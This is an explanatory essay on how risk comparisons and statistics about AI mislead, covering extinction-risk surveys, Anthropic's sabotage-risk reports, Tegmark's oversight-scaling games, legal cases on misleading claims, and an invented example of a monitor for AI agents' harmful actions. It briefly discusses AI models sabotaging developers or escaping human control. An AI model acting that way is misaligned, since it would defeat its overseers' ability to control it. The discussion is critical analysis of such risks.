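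Grace describes an even larger shift in an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023). Some people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than other people's. Grace doubts that such a surprising result, seen only once, would hold up among people used to numbers. It is also unclear which answers were closer to the truth. But an estimate that might change this much with the way the question is asked isn't as reliable as a crash rate.

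Calling the estimates "made-up" goes too far, because the respondents knew the field and there are serious arguments behind their concern. But they had no evidence comparable to a crack in a plane's wing. If half of a plane's engineers expected a 10 percent chance of a crash, they would presumably have found a fault that other engineers could inspect. Much of the alarm in the comparison comes from that imagined fault. Correcting the figure from 10 percent to 5 would make little difference, since few people would board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing.

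The essay's complaint was that humanity, unlike a plane passenger, can't choose to stay behind. The plane comparison therefore understates the objection to AI risk, because people object more to risks that others impose on them. But it also leaves out what people would gain or lose by staying behind. In the 2022 survey, the average respondent gave a 14 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI and a 24 percent chance to an extremely good one.

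### Ten percent by when, and of what?

A flight lasts a few hours, but the question in the 2022 survey had no deadline. The table shows how much the length of the period matters, assuming the risk stays constant from year to year.

| Claim | Chance in one year | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent over 50 years | 0.21% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 10 percent over 10 years | 1.05% | 10% | 41% |
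| 10 percent a year | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |

The first row comes from solving (1 − *p*)^50 = 0.9 for the yearly chance *p*. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe in any six hours is about 1 in 700,000, roughly 13 times the risk of a fatal accident on a flight. A developer could use this to make the danger sound modest, but that would also be misleading, because people remain exposed to the risk after the six hours end.

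Public estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe often leave out the period they cover. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) leaves out the decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

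Williams's estimate is 70 percent in three years, and Hubinger's is 10 percent in a decade. If the risk is the same each year, these come to about 33 percent and 1 percent a year, so Williams's annual figure is more than thirty times Hubinger's, although the totals differ only sevenfold. Williams's estimate also assumes that governments don't act.

The risk may not be constant, either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models part of the danger as attached to each step up in capability, because a stronger model has properties that nobody yet knows. On that view, slowing down spreads the same danger over more months without reducing it, and a yearly rate says more about the pace of development than about how dangerous each step is. (Slowing down could still help if researchers used the time to make the next step safer.)

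People also mean different things by catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The paper's examples of such an outcome include a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina passed with about $125 billion of damage. Anyone who quoted this result beside a survey about human extinction would be comparing outcomes of very different severity.

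### Reactors, aircraft and the atomic bomb

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared estimates of extinction risk from AI with the safety targets for nuclear plants and aircraft, and argues that a technology that could end humanity should have to meet a stricter target than either. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for no more than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Comparing a 10 percent estimate of extinction risk with "1 in 10,000" makes AI look 1,000 times as dangerous as a reactor, but the reactor target is a yearly rate. If the 10 percent covers 50 years, the yearly risk is about 21 times the target.

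Aviation regulators want any type of catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe over 50 years is a rate of about 240 per billion hours. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the aviation target applies to each type of failure separately, and a plane can fail in many ways.

A safety target for nuclear reactors is a goal, while the actual meltdown rate comes from operating history. At least five commercial reactors have melted down worldwide in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Russell wants a stricter target for AI because extinction would be far worse than a meltdown.

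Russell's argument is much stronger as a point about evidence. A nuclear operator has to calculate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators, and a regulator can check the work. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that no existing technique provides quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI. The comparison therefore shows that AI developers can't demonstrate that they meet a target like the nuclear industry's, but it doesn't show that AI misses that target by any particular factor.

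Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants companies to do the calculation anyway. Before the first atomic test, physicists worked out whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Tegmark proposed a "Compton constant" for AI, named after the physicist Arthur Compton, which would be the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. In 2025, Tegmark put it above 90 percent for a race to build such systems. (Even Compton's own number is uncertain. Pearl Buck's 1959 article based on an interview with Compton gives a limit of about three in a million, and the Guardian's report on Tegmark's proposal gives odds of just under one in three million.)

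Tegmark's estimate accompanied *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with three students. They had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games, and rated the models as chess players are rated. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 10 points in 11 games. Tegmark and the students estimated that, with the same gap between models, supervision would succeed 52 percent of the time in a debating game and 9 to 14 percent of the time in the other three.

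A 90 percent chance of losing control of the Earth follows from the game results only if the games resemble real supervision, developers let so large a gap open up, they have no other safeguards, and one failure is enough. The bomb physicists could use physical laws to calculate how quickly burning air would lose heat, and they concluded that the fire would go out. Nobody has equivalent laws for AI. "Constant" is also a poor name for a probability that depends on what companies and governments decide. Tegmark is right to want the assumptions stated so that people can dispute them, but the comparison with Compton makes the result seem more reliable than those assumptions justify.

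### Steam engines, jets and asteroids

The most common reassuring comparison is between AI and earlier technologies that frightened people but turned out well. Harari conceded that steam engines and airplanes had caused similar fears and that "in the end it was okay", but argued that industrial societies first went through a century or more of disastrous experiments (Fortune, 2023).

The historical argument is also statistically weak. Suppose humanity has adopted 30 transformative technologies and survived them all. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a chance of up to about 10 percent that the next one will be fatal, which is the figure the comparison is meant to rebut. Even this limit is too favorable to the argument, because only a civilization that survived could compile such a record. The record is still some evidence against the claims that doom is nearly certain and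 that frightening technologies are generally deadly.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in 2024 that calls to control superintelligent AI were like a demand in 1925 to regulate aircraft carrying hundreds of people across oceans at near the speed of sound. LeCun was right that engineers can't easily make a machine safe before they know how it works. But aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, and no one would be alive to learn from human extinction. The comparison also assumes that dangerous AI is decades away. But in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

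LeCun has also called extinction by AI less likely than extinction by an asteroid. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the risk from AI, which range from LeCun's, below 0.01 percent, to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's, 99.9 percent. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, which is a chance of about one in a million per century. A 0.01 percent chance is a hundred times that. Geologists can estimate the asteroid rate from craters, but LeCun's figure for AI is as much a personal judgment as the 10 percent in the plane comparison and should be treated the same way.

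Comparisons with past technologies can be used to reassure or to alarm. Laura Weidinger, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people had "better be intentional" about introducing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Moment (2023) that the Industrial Revolution might be too small a comparison, and suggested the rise of the human species. That comparison is alarming because of what the rise of humans meant for most other species, but it assumes that AI will far surpass people, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

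### "Very low" and "a strong chance"

Describing a risk in words instead of numbers can hide all of these problems. *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (Kohout, 2026) quoted the researcher whose resignation preceded Hubinger's remark as seeing "a strong chance" that everyone could die in the immediate future. The same week, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *The AI Risk Spectrum* had listed Christiano's estimate as 46 percent. Christiano may well have become more worried, but readers can't tell from "meaningful" whether the new figure is 2 percent or 60 percent.

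The best evidence on how people interpret phrases like "very unlikely" comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for chances above 90 percent and "very unlikely" for chances below 10 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the phrases were meant to convey. For both phrases, readers' estimates were closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. The estimates also varied widely, partly in line with readers' existing views on climate change. When the sentences included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", estimates were closer to the intended meaning and to one another. Budescu and colleagues found the same advantage in 2014 across 24 countries and 17 languages.

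AI researchers have no agreed scale for words like "unlikely". In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts defined "unlikely" as 21 to 40 percent and "quite unlikely" as 0 to 20 percent. A researcher could therefore have called a 15 percent chance of extinction "quite unlikely", though few people would describe it that way.

In its first report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, in 2025, Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It meant the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In its April update on Claude Mythos Preview, it again called the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. That description would fit a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in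 50. But Anthropic's reports explain its reasoning at length, so an expert can judge the argument without a number.

The reports' "very low" and Hubinger's 10 percent both come from Anthropic, but they don't contradict each other. The reports assess particular models, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten years of AI. A reader who took either statement as Anthropic's view of "AI risk" would be misled.

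Developers could give a range, or a limit such as "very low (we think less than 1 in 1,000 while this model is in use)", and say that it is a judgment. This would address their fair objection that a precise number would imply knowledge they don't have. If they can't rule out 1 in 50, readers need to know that. Budescu's results also suggest that vagueness may not help a developer who wants to reassure people, since some readers will take "very low" to mean a higher chance than the developer intended.

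### The case for a vivid comparison

Harari and colleagues could reply that "10 percent" sounds small. People ignore a 10 percent chance of rain, and Holt's answer suggests that the plane comparison made him take the same number seriously. A comparison can convey how bad the outcome would be, which a bare percentage can't. Correcting the details of the survey also doesn't make a 5 percent chance of extinction tolerable.

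Grace also defends asking for such guesses. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys proved them wrong. Governments also have to decide whether to speed up AI development or restrain it, and either choice relies on a guess about how dangerous AI is. Refusing to estimate the danger leaves that guess to whoever is in charge. Both arguments are sound, and neither requires presenting a guess as if it were a plane crash rate. Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates that call for urgent investigation.

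A writer who wants only to convey the size of 10 percent could compare it with the chance of correctly guessing the last digit of a stranger's phone number. Unlike a comparison with a plane that has a cracked wing, this doesn't imply a known defect. It still suggests that somebody knows the odds, so the writer should add that nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe.

### Rewriting the claim

The essay could have made its point without the plane. This version uses the 2023 survey, the largest in the series:

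In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied (15 percent of those it reached). It asked 1,321 of the respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and at least half said 5 percent or more. The question had no deadline. The median answer to a similar question about losing control of AI was 10 percent. These are personal judgments that vary enormously, and nobody can check them against past cases the way airlines can check the risk of a crash. But nobody has shown that the risk is negligible, and such a disaster would also harm people who never agreed to take the risk.

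## What the law requires of comparisons in marketing, filings and testimony

In the United States, a company can break the law by advertising a literally true comparison that misleads buyers. An executive who makes the same comparison under oath to a Senate committee has probably not committed perjury. The table summarizes the main American rules.

| Setting | What the law forbids | Who has to prove what | Is a literally true comparison safe? |
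|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Claims likely to mislead reasonable buyers, or made without evidence | The regulator must show that the claim was misleading or that the company lacked evidence for it | No |
| Statements to investors | Material falsehoods and misleading half-truths | Investors must also show intent or extreme recklessness | No, but investors rarely find it easy to win |
| AI safety disclosures in California | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The attorney general must show that the statement was misleading, and the developer can plead good faith | No |
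| Sworn testimony | Material statements the witness doesn't believe | Prosecutors must prove the falsehood and the disbelief beyond reasonable doubt | Usually |

### Net impression and prior evidence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal law against deceptive advertising. It treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC judges the "net impression" of the whole advertisement, so an ad with accurate small print can still be deceptive. In 2006, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this test and ruled against a company that had mailed out checks for about $3.50. Anyone who cashed one agreed to pay for monthly internet service, as the small print on the back correctly explained. The FTC doesn't have to show that a company meant to mislead anyone,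 or that most people were misled, since a significant minority is enough.

The FTC also requires substantiation, meaning that a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company that guesses correctly has still broken the law. The evidence must support what reasonable buyers take the claim to mean. If they take "faster than a heartbeat" to mean that a supervisor can stop an AI agent in time, the warning company needs evidence of that, and its nine timings don't provide any. The FTC expects stronger evidence when a false claim could do more harm. Customers and competitors who sue over an advertisement generally must prove that the claim was false or misleading, not merely unsupported.

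### Ninety-eight percent and a coin toss

Workado sold software that detects AI-written text and advertised it as over 98 percent accurate on text of all types. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, although customers were submitting marketing material. The model correctly classified about 53 percent of non-academic text written by AI.

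The FTC alleged that the 98 percent claim was false or misleading, or that Workado had no adequate evidence for it when it made the claim. The second allegation would have been enough, and easier to prove, because the FTC could have proved it without establishing the detector's true accuracy. Workado settled, so no court ruled on either. For 20 years, the company may not advertise how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence", and it must describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

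Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's director of consumer protection, said the detector did "no better than a coin toss", according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*. This familiar comparison may also be unfair, depending on what the 53 percent measures. If it covers only AI-written text, the detector caught 53 percent of that text. A coin would catch about as much, but it would also flag half of all human writing. Suppose Workado's detector wrongly flagged only 2 percent of human writing. Given 500 texts of each kind, it would flag 265 written by AI and 10 written by people, so 96 percent of its flags would be right, compared with 50 percent of the coin's. In a press release, however, the FTC described the 53 percent as the accuracy on "general-purpose content". If half of that content was human writing, the coin is a fair comparison.

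### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. The two limits are equal.

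After an investigation, the Texas Attorney General announced in 2024 that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figures. The Attorney General gave no measured rate, so outsiders can't tell who was right. The company said the settlement was not financial, according to Healthcare Dive.

Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. By the rule of three, somebody would have had to check about 300,000 of them against patients' records, and find none with a severe error, to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of severe errors was below 1 in 100,000. The claim also depends on whether the rate is per summary or per statement. If a summary contains 20 statements and the rate is 1 in 100,000 statements, about 1 summary in 5,000 has a severe error.

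The settlement deals with part of this problem. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces must either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. An audit would help hospitals more, because a clear definition doesn't show that the number is right. The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that Texas can end it after one year on request.

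### The autopilot comparison

Tesla's product name "Autopilot" is itself a familiar comparison to an aircraft's autopilot. The Center for Auto Safety's *CWD and CAS Tesla Autopilot Letter to DMV 2019* (2019) complained to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that Elon Musk had made the comparison explicitly. Tesla has long defended the name by saying that an aircraft's autopilot still needs a pilot. That is true, but most people have never flown a plane and may think that the autopilot does everything. A pilot at cruising altitude also usually has much longer to take over than a driver in traffic.

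The California DMV brought a case against Tesla in 2023, and an administrative law judge heard it over five days in July 2025. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025) reports that the department adopted the judge's findings that both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes the judge as calling "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false". "Autopilot" had a defensible literal meaning and was not unambiguously false, but a reasonable person could still believe that a car on Autopilot didn't need their constant attention, and the judge found that Tesla had exploited the ambiguity.

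The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the sales suspension. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend either license.

Tesla had sued a few days earlier to overturn the ruling. According to Electrek, Tesla argued that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused. Electrek, a persistent critic of Tesla's marketing, reports that the company's own survey found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. If that is right, Tesla's argument is weak. The DMV's case rests on state law, but a third of buyers would easily count as a significant minority under the FTC's test.

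### "Safer than a human driver" in court

A suit by Tesla's investors appears to be the closest any court has come to testing a familiar comparison between an AI system's safety and a human's. The investors alleged that Tesla and Musk misled them from 2019 to 2023 about the safety and progress of Tesla's driving software. Securities law covers half-truths as well as falsehoods. In a 2024 case, the Supreme Court illustrated a half-truth with a child who has eaten a whole cake and tells his parents that he had dessert.

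In 2024, the trial court dismissed the investors' suit. Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense* reports that the court held statements such as "superhuman" and "absurdly safe" to be puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. This rule makes some sense, since nobody can measure "absurdly safe", but it gives companies a reason to prefer words like "superhuman" to claims that can be checked, such as "seven-fold improvement".

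The appeal depended on what the comparison meant. In the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), three judges noted that Tesla told drivers to stay fully attentive. They concluded that Musk had claimed only that "a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it", not that the software drove more safely than people. They found that the investors hadn't alleged facts showing that this claim was false or that Musk had been deliberately reckless. In January 2026, the judges refused to rehear the case, as Mealey's reported.

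Tesla could not fairly present the decision as a ruling that its safety statistics are sound. The courts dismissed the suit before anyone examined the evidence, the decision sets no precedent, and Tesla's sevenfold claim to the Senate in 2026 came too late to be considered. The judges' reading would make that claim harder to defend, because Tesla's own comparison of driving with and without the technology shows only about a twofold difference.

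Tesla's buyers have a separate suit over its claim that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware for full self-driving. A trial judge let thousands of them sue together, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that in October 2026 because they couldn't show that all of them had been exposed to the claim. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the court did not decide whether the claim was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have asked the full court to review the decision. If it stands, customers will find it hard to sue together over a website comparison that only some of them read. Regulators can still act against an advertisement without showing who saw it.

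No court appears to have tested a numerical comparison such as "seven times safer" against the data behind it.

### What AI developers disclose about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained an AI model using more than 10^26 calculations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids them to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from these models or how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. A literally true statement can therefore break the law if it misleads, but the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

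Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that breaks the rule faces no fine under SB 53.

"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow meaning in *California SB 53* (2025), which limits it to the risk of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. SB 53 would probably not cover comparisons about how a chatbot treats suicidal users or how often a robotaxi crashes.

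Suppose a large developer announces that its model "helped novices in a laboratory no more than an internet search did", citing the 2025 trial with a harmless virus. The sentence accurately reports who finished but misleadingly omits that the trial was small and tested older models. The attorney general could sue, and the developer would probably argue that it had relied in good faith on a published experiment. That defense should fail if the developer's own scientists had warned it about the trial's limits.

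A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a real problem, since a careful lawyer will prefer silence to a number that might be wrong. The exception for good faith reduces it, and large developers can't stay completely silent because SB 53 requires them to publish a safety framework and a summary of their risk assessments. But they can still use vague terms such as "very low", which would be hard to prove misleading because nobody has agreed what it means.

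New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It lets the state's attorney general sue large developers for making false statements or failing to file required reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors could find slow warnings that a reassuring median doesn't show, if their task includes checking the company's public statements.

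The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who sells a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to declare its accuracy in the instructions for use, along with the metrics used and any known circumstances that could change the result. A seller could still advertise "as accurate as an experienced recruiter", but a buyer could look up the declared figure. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act leaves companies considerable freedom to choose the metric, so the declared accuracy can still be uninformative. For example, a detector that never flags anything is highly accurate if the thing it is meant to detect is rare.

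EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Cars mostly fall under separate rules. In the United States, Senators Markey and Blumenthal complained in a letter that a carmaker can obey the federal crash-reporting order while misleading the public about how safe its cars are, because regulators don't require anyone to verify the statistics it advertises.

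### Literal truth under oath

Federal law defines perjury as willfully stating under oath something material that the witness does not believe to be true. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether this covers a true but misleading answer. Samuel Bronston's film company was in bankruptcy proceedings, and a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. Bronston said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had, and Bronston answered that the company had kept an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but Bronston had also kept a personal Swiss account for about five years.

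A jury convicted Bronston, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The justices accepted that in casual conversation people might infer that he had never had a personal account, which Grice would call an implicature. But they held that a witness does not commit perjury by implying something false, even if he means to mislead. They said the lawyer should have noticed that Bronston hadn't answered the question and asked it again.

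The justices were stricter about numbers. The trial judge had given the jury the example of a person who enters a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. The Supreme Court doubted that this answer was even technically true, because an answer's truth depends on the question. Suppose a senator asks the warning company how long its slowest warning took, and the correct answer is five seconds. "Half a second" would be false. "Our median is half a second" would be true but wouldn't answer the question, so under *Bronston* it would probably not be perjury.

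A separate federal law, section 1001 of the criminal code, punishes lying to the government even without an oath. It also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", although courts generally require that the person had a duty to disclose it. In Congress, the law applies only to committee investigations and certain administrative matters, so it may not cover replies to a single senator's letter, such as those the self-driving companies sent to Markey.

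The Supreme Court took a similar view of another false-statement law. According to The Federal Docket's *Thompson v. United States (U.S. Supreme Court, March 2025)* (2025), Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank that later failed. He told the federal agency collecting the debt that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of one of his loans, without mentioning the rest. The justices unanimously held that the law did not cover statements that are "misleading but not false", as SCOTUSblog's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) puts it. They left the lower courts to decide whether Thompson's statement was false. Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements from False Statement Liability* says the decision could affect cases under similar laws.

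### Why testimony gets more protection than advertising

In a footnote to *Bronston*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained why the law of fraud is stricter than the law of perjury. Someone committing fraud "selects and arranges" what the victim hears, whereas a lawyer questioning a witness largely controls what information the witness gives. Advertising law can be strict for the same reason. Buyers can't cross-examine an advertisement, so the company that wrote it should be responsible for the impression it gives.

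This explanation doesn't fit prepared testimony very well. When Lars Moravy of Tesla told senators about a "seven-fold improvement", he wasn't answering a lawyer's question. Tesla chose the kind of crash, the comparator and the multiple, much as it would in an advertisement. Yet perjury depends only on whether the words were true and whether the witness believed them. A witness can therefore prepare a misleading comparison in advance and receive the protection that the Court designed for people under questioning.

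Making misleading testimony a crime would still be a mistake. Jurors would have to guess what a witness had meant to imply, and the Court warned in *Bronston* that harsh rules could discourage people from testifying. An engineer who had to worry about every possible inference from a statistic might refuse to offer any. Senators can also ask follow-up questions, which buyers can't, though the rule is much harder to defend if they don't ask them.

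In a good follow-up, a committee member asks for a particular number, such as "How many of your warnings took longer than one second, and how many did you test?" A witness can easily answer a general question like "Is your system safe?" with another comparison. The question to ask about Moravy's claim was whether Tesla had counted the same kind of crash on both sides. Members can also send written questions after a hearing, when their staff have had time to look up the definitions and the witness has had time to check the figures. If they ask in writing for the worst case and the witness replies with a median, the omission is easy to see.

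Witnesses can correct the record in writing too, but a correction doesn't undo perjury. In 1937, the Supreme Court held that a man who lied to a Senate subcommittee was guilty even though he later returned and told the truth. A witness who made an honest but misleading comparison has committed no crime, and risks much less by sending the committee the missing figures.

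## A procedure for writing and checking a comparison

The nine steps below are for anyone writing an everyday comparison or checking someone else's. Some are based on experiments, and others on published standards for testing AI systems and reporting the results. Three are untested proposals based on mistakes that companies and their critics have made, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

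| Step | Sign that it has failed | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision the audience faces | No plausible value of the number would change what they do | Standards |
| 2. State the quantity, unit, statistic and denominator | Two careful readers work out different totals | Standards, and experiments on number formats |
| 3. Choose a comparator that plays the same role | The product could beat the comparator and still fail at its job | Untested proposal |
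| 4. Match the conditions | The two sides differ in definitions, places, time limits or tools | Standards |
| 5. Check that the comparator can tell good values from bad | A dangerous value would fit the same sentence | Untested proposal |
| 6. Add the worst case and the confidence interval | Readers can't tell how bad the failures get, or how much the result owes to chance | Standards |
| 7. Imagine that the number had been unfavorable | The writer would have picked a different comparator | Untested proposal |
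| 8. Test the wording on readers | Many of them come away with a false belief that matters | Experiments |
| 9. Publish the source and correct errors | Outsiders can't trace the number, or can't tell what changed | Standards |

The order of the steps matters because a mistake in an early step can waste the work on later ones. For example, a company could correctly calculate a confidence interval for a delay that is irrelevant to the buyer's decision.

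### What the published standards cover

For crash rates, researchers can use the RAVE checklist, which covers studies of self-driving cars' past crashes. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), researchers who use it should match the crashes they count to the driving they count, and account for geography, road type and operating conditions. Tesla could hardly have claimed a sevenfold improvement if it had followed the checklist. The checklist doesn't apply to delays or benchmark scores.

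The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on benchmark scores in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and advises against generalizing a score beyond the benchmark's intended scope.

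Two responses to the draft identified gaps. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs wanted evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because a badly formatted answer and a deleted database lower an accuracy score equally. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) objected that the advice on qualifying claims neglects non-technical readers. The Box Commons is a little-known group that wants independent certification of AI agents, but its objection is a good one, since those readers are the most likely to be given a score in the form of a familiar comparison.

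In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper tells evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring and to make sure that any human baseline is statistically robust. It also warns about "saturated" benchmarks, on which the best models all score about the same. It explicitly excludes the interpretation of results, which is the stage at which a score gets described as "PhD-level".

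*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most detailed of these standards, with 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. For full credit, for example, a developer has to state how many times it ran the test and how long human participants typically spent on a question. The criteria apply only to the reporting, so a clear description of a bad test could get full credit.

### An invented claim

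Suppose the company that sells monitoring software for AI agents has replaced its nine timings with proper tests. Its marketing department drafts this claim:

> Our monitor warns you faster than a heartbeat, catches 96 percent of harmful actions and beats human security experts.

The engineers have these results:

| What the company tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Delay from the start of a harmful action to the warning, for 2,000 warnings | Median 0.5 seconds; 40 took more than 5 seconds; the slowest took 14 |
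| 200 staged harmful actions, with the software on | Software flagged 192; supervisors stopped 130 before any damage |
| 200 staged harmful actions, with the software off | Supervisors stopped 24 before any damage |
| Harmless actions in ordinary use | Software flagged 1 percent |
| Benchmark of 250 activity logs | Software judged 88 percent correctly; six security engineers averaged 81 percent |

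The results support every part of the draft if it is read literally. But the buyer has to decide whether to let agents work on customer records with one supervisor watching, and the draft leaves out the most important number for that decision. That number is the share of harmful actions the supervisor stops in time, which was 130 out of 200.

"Catches 96 percent" also omits the false alarm rate and the denominator, which is 200 actions that the company staged. Suppose 1 action in 2,000 is harmful in ordinary use. Out of 100,000 actions, 50 are harmful, and the software flags 48 of them along with about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 1 warning in 22 is for a harmful action.

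The company can round this to 1 in 20, which should be easier to remember, judging by the experiment in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*.

A heartbeat is a poor comparator because it is unrelated to how long an agent takes to do damage. The results with the software off are a much better comparator, because the buyer could already have a supervisor watch the agents without the software. The buyer could also make agents wait for approval before any risky action, and the company should mention this option even if it loses some sales.

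The company randomly assigned the 400 staged actions to run with the software on or off, so the two groups should have been about equally hard to stop to begin with. The benchmark comparison is less fair. Suppose the engineers had one minute per log and couldn't look anything up, while the software had no such limits. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to disclose differences like these. With those differences disclosed, "beats human security experts" would mean very little, so it is better to drop the comparison.

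A writer can check whether a comparator distinguishes good values from bad ones by putting a dangerous value into the sentence. If an agent can delete a table of customer records in 0.3 seconds, a warning after half a second is too late, but it is still "faster than a heartbeat". The comparison using staged actions passes this check, because if supervisors had stopped only 30 of 200 with the software on, compared with 24 with it off, anyone could see that the software barely helped.

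The next step is to examine the worst cases. One warning in 50 took more than five seconds, and those warnings are the most likely to come too late. The company should also check what happened in the 70 cases that supervisors failed to stop. Suppose they could have undone the damage in 67 of them, but the other three would have destroyed data permanently. The buyer needs to know about those three, because a count of failures weights all 70 equally.

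The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of actions stopped is 58 to 71 percent with the software and 8 to 17 percent without it. The intervals are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

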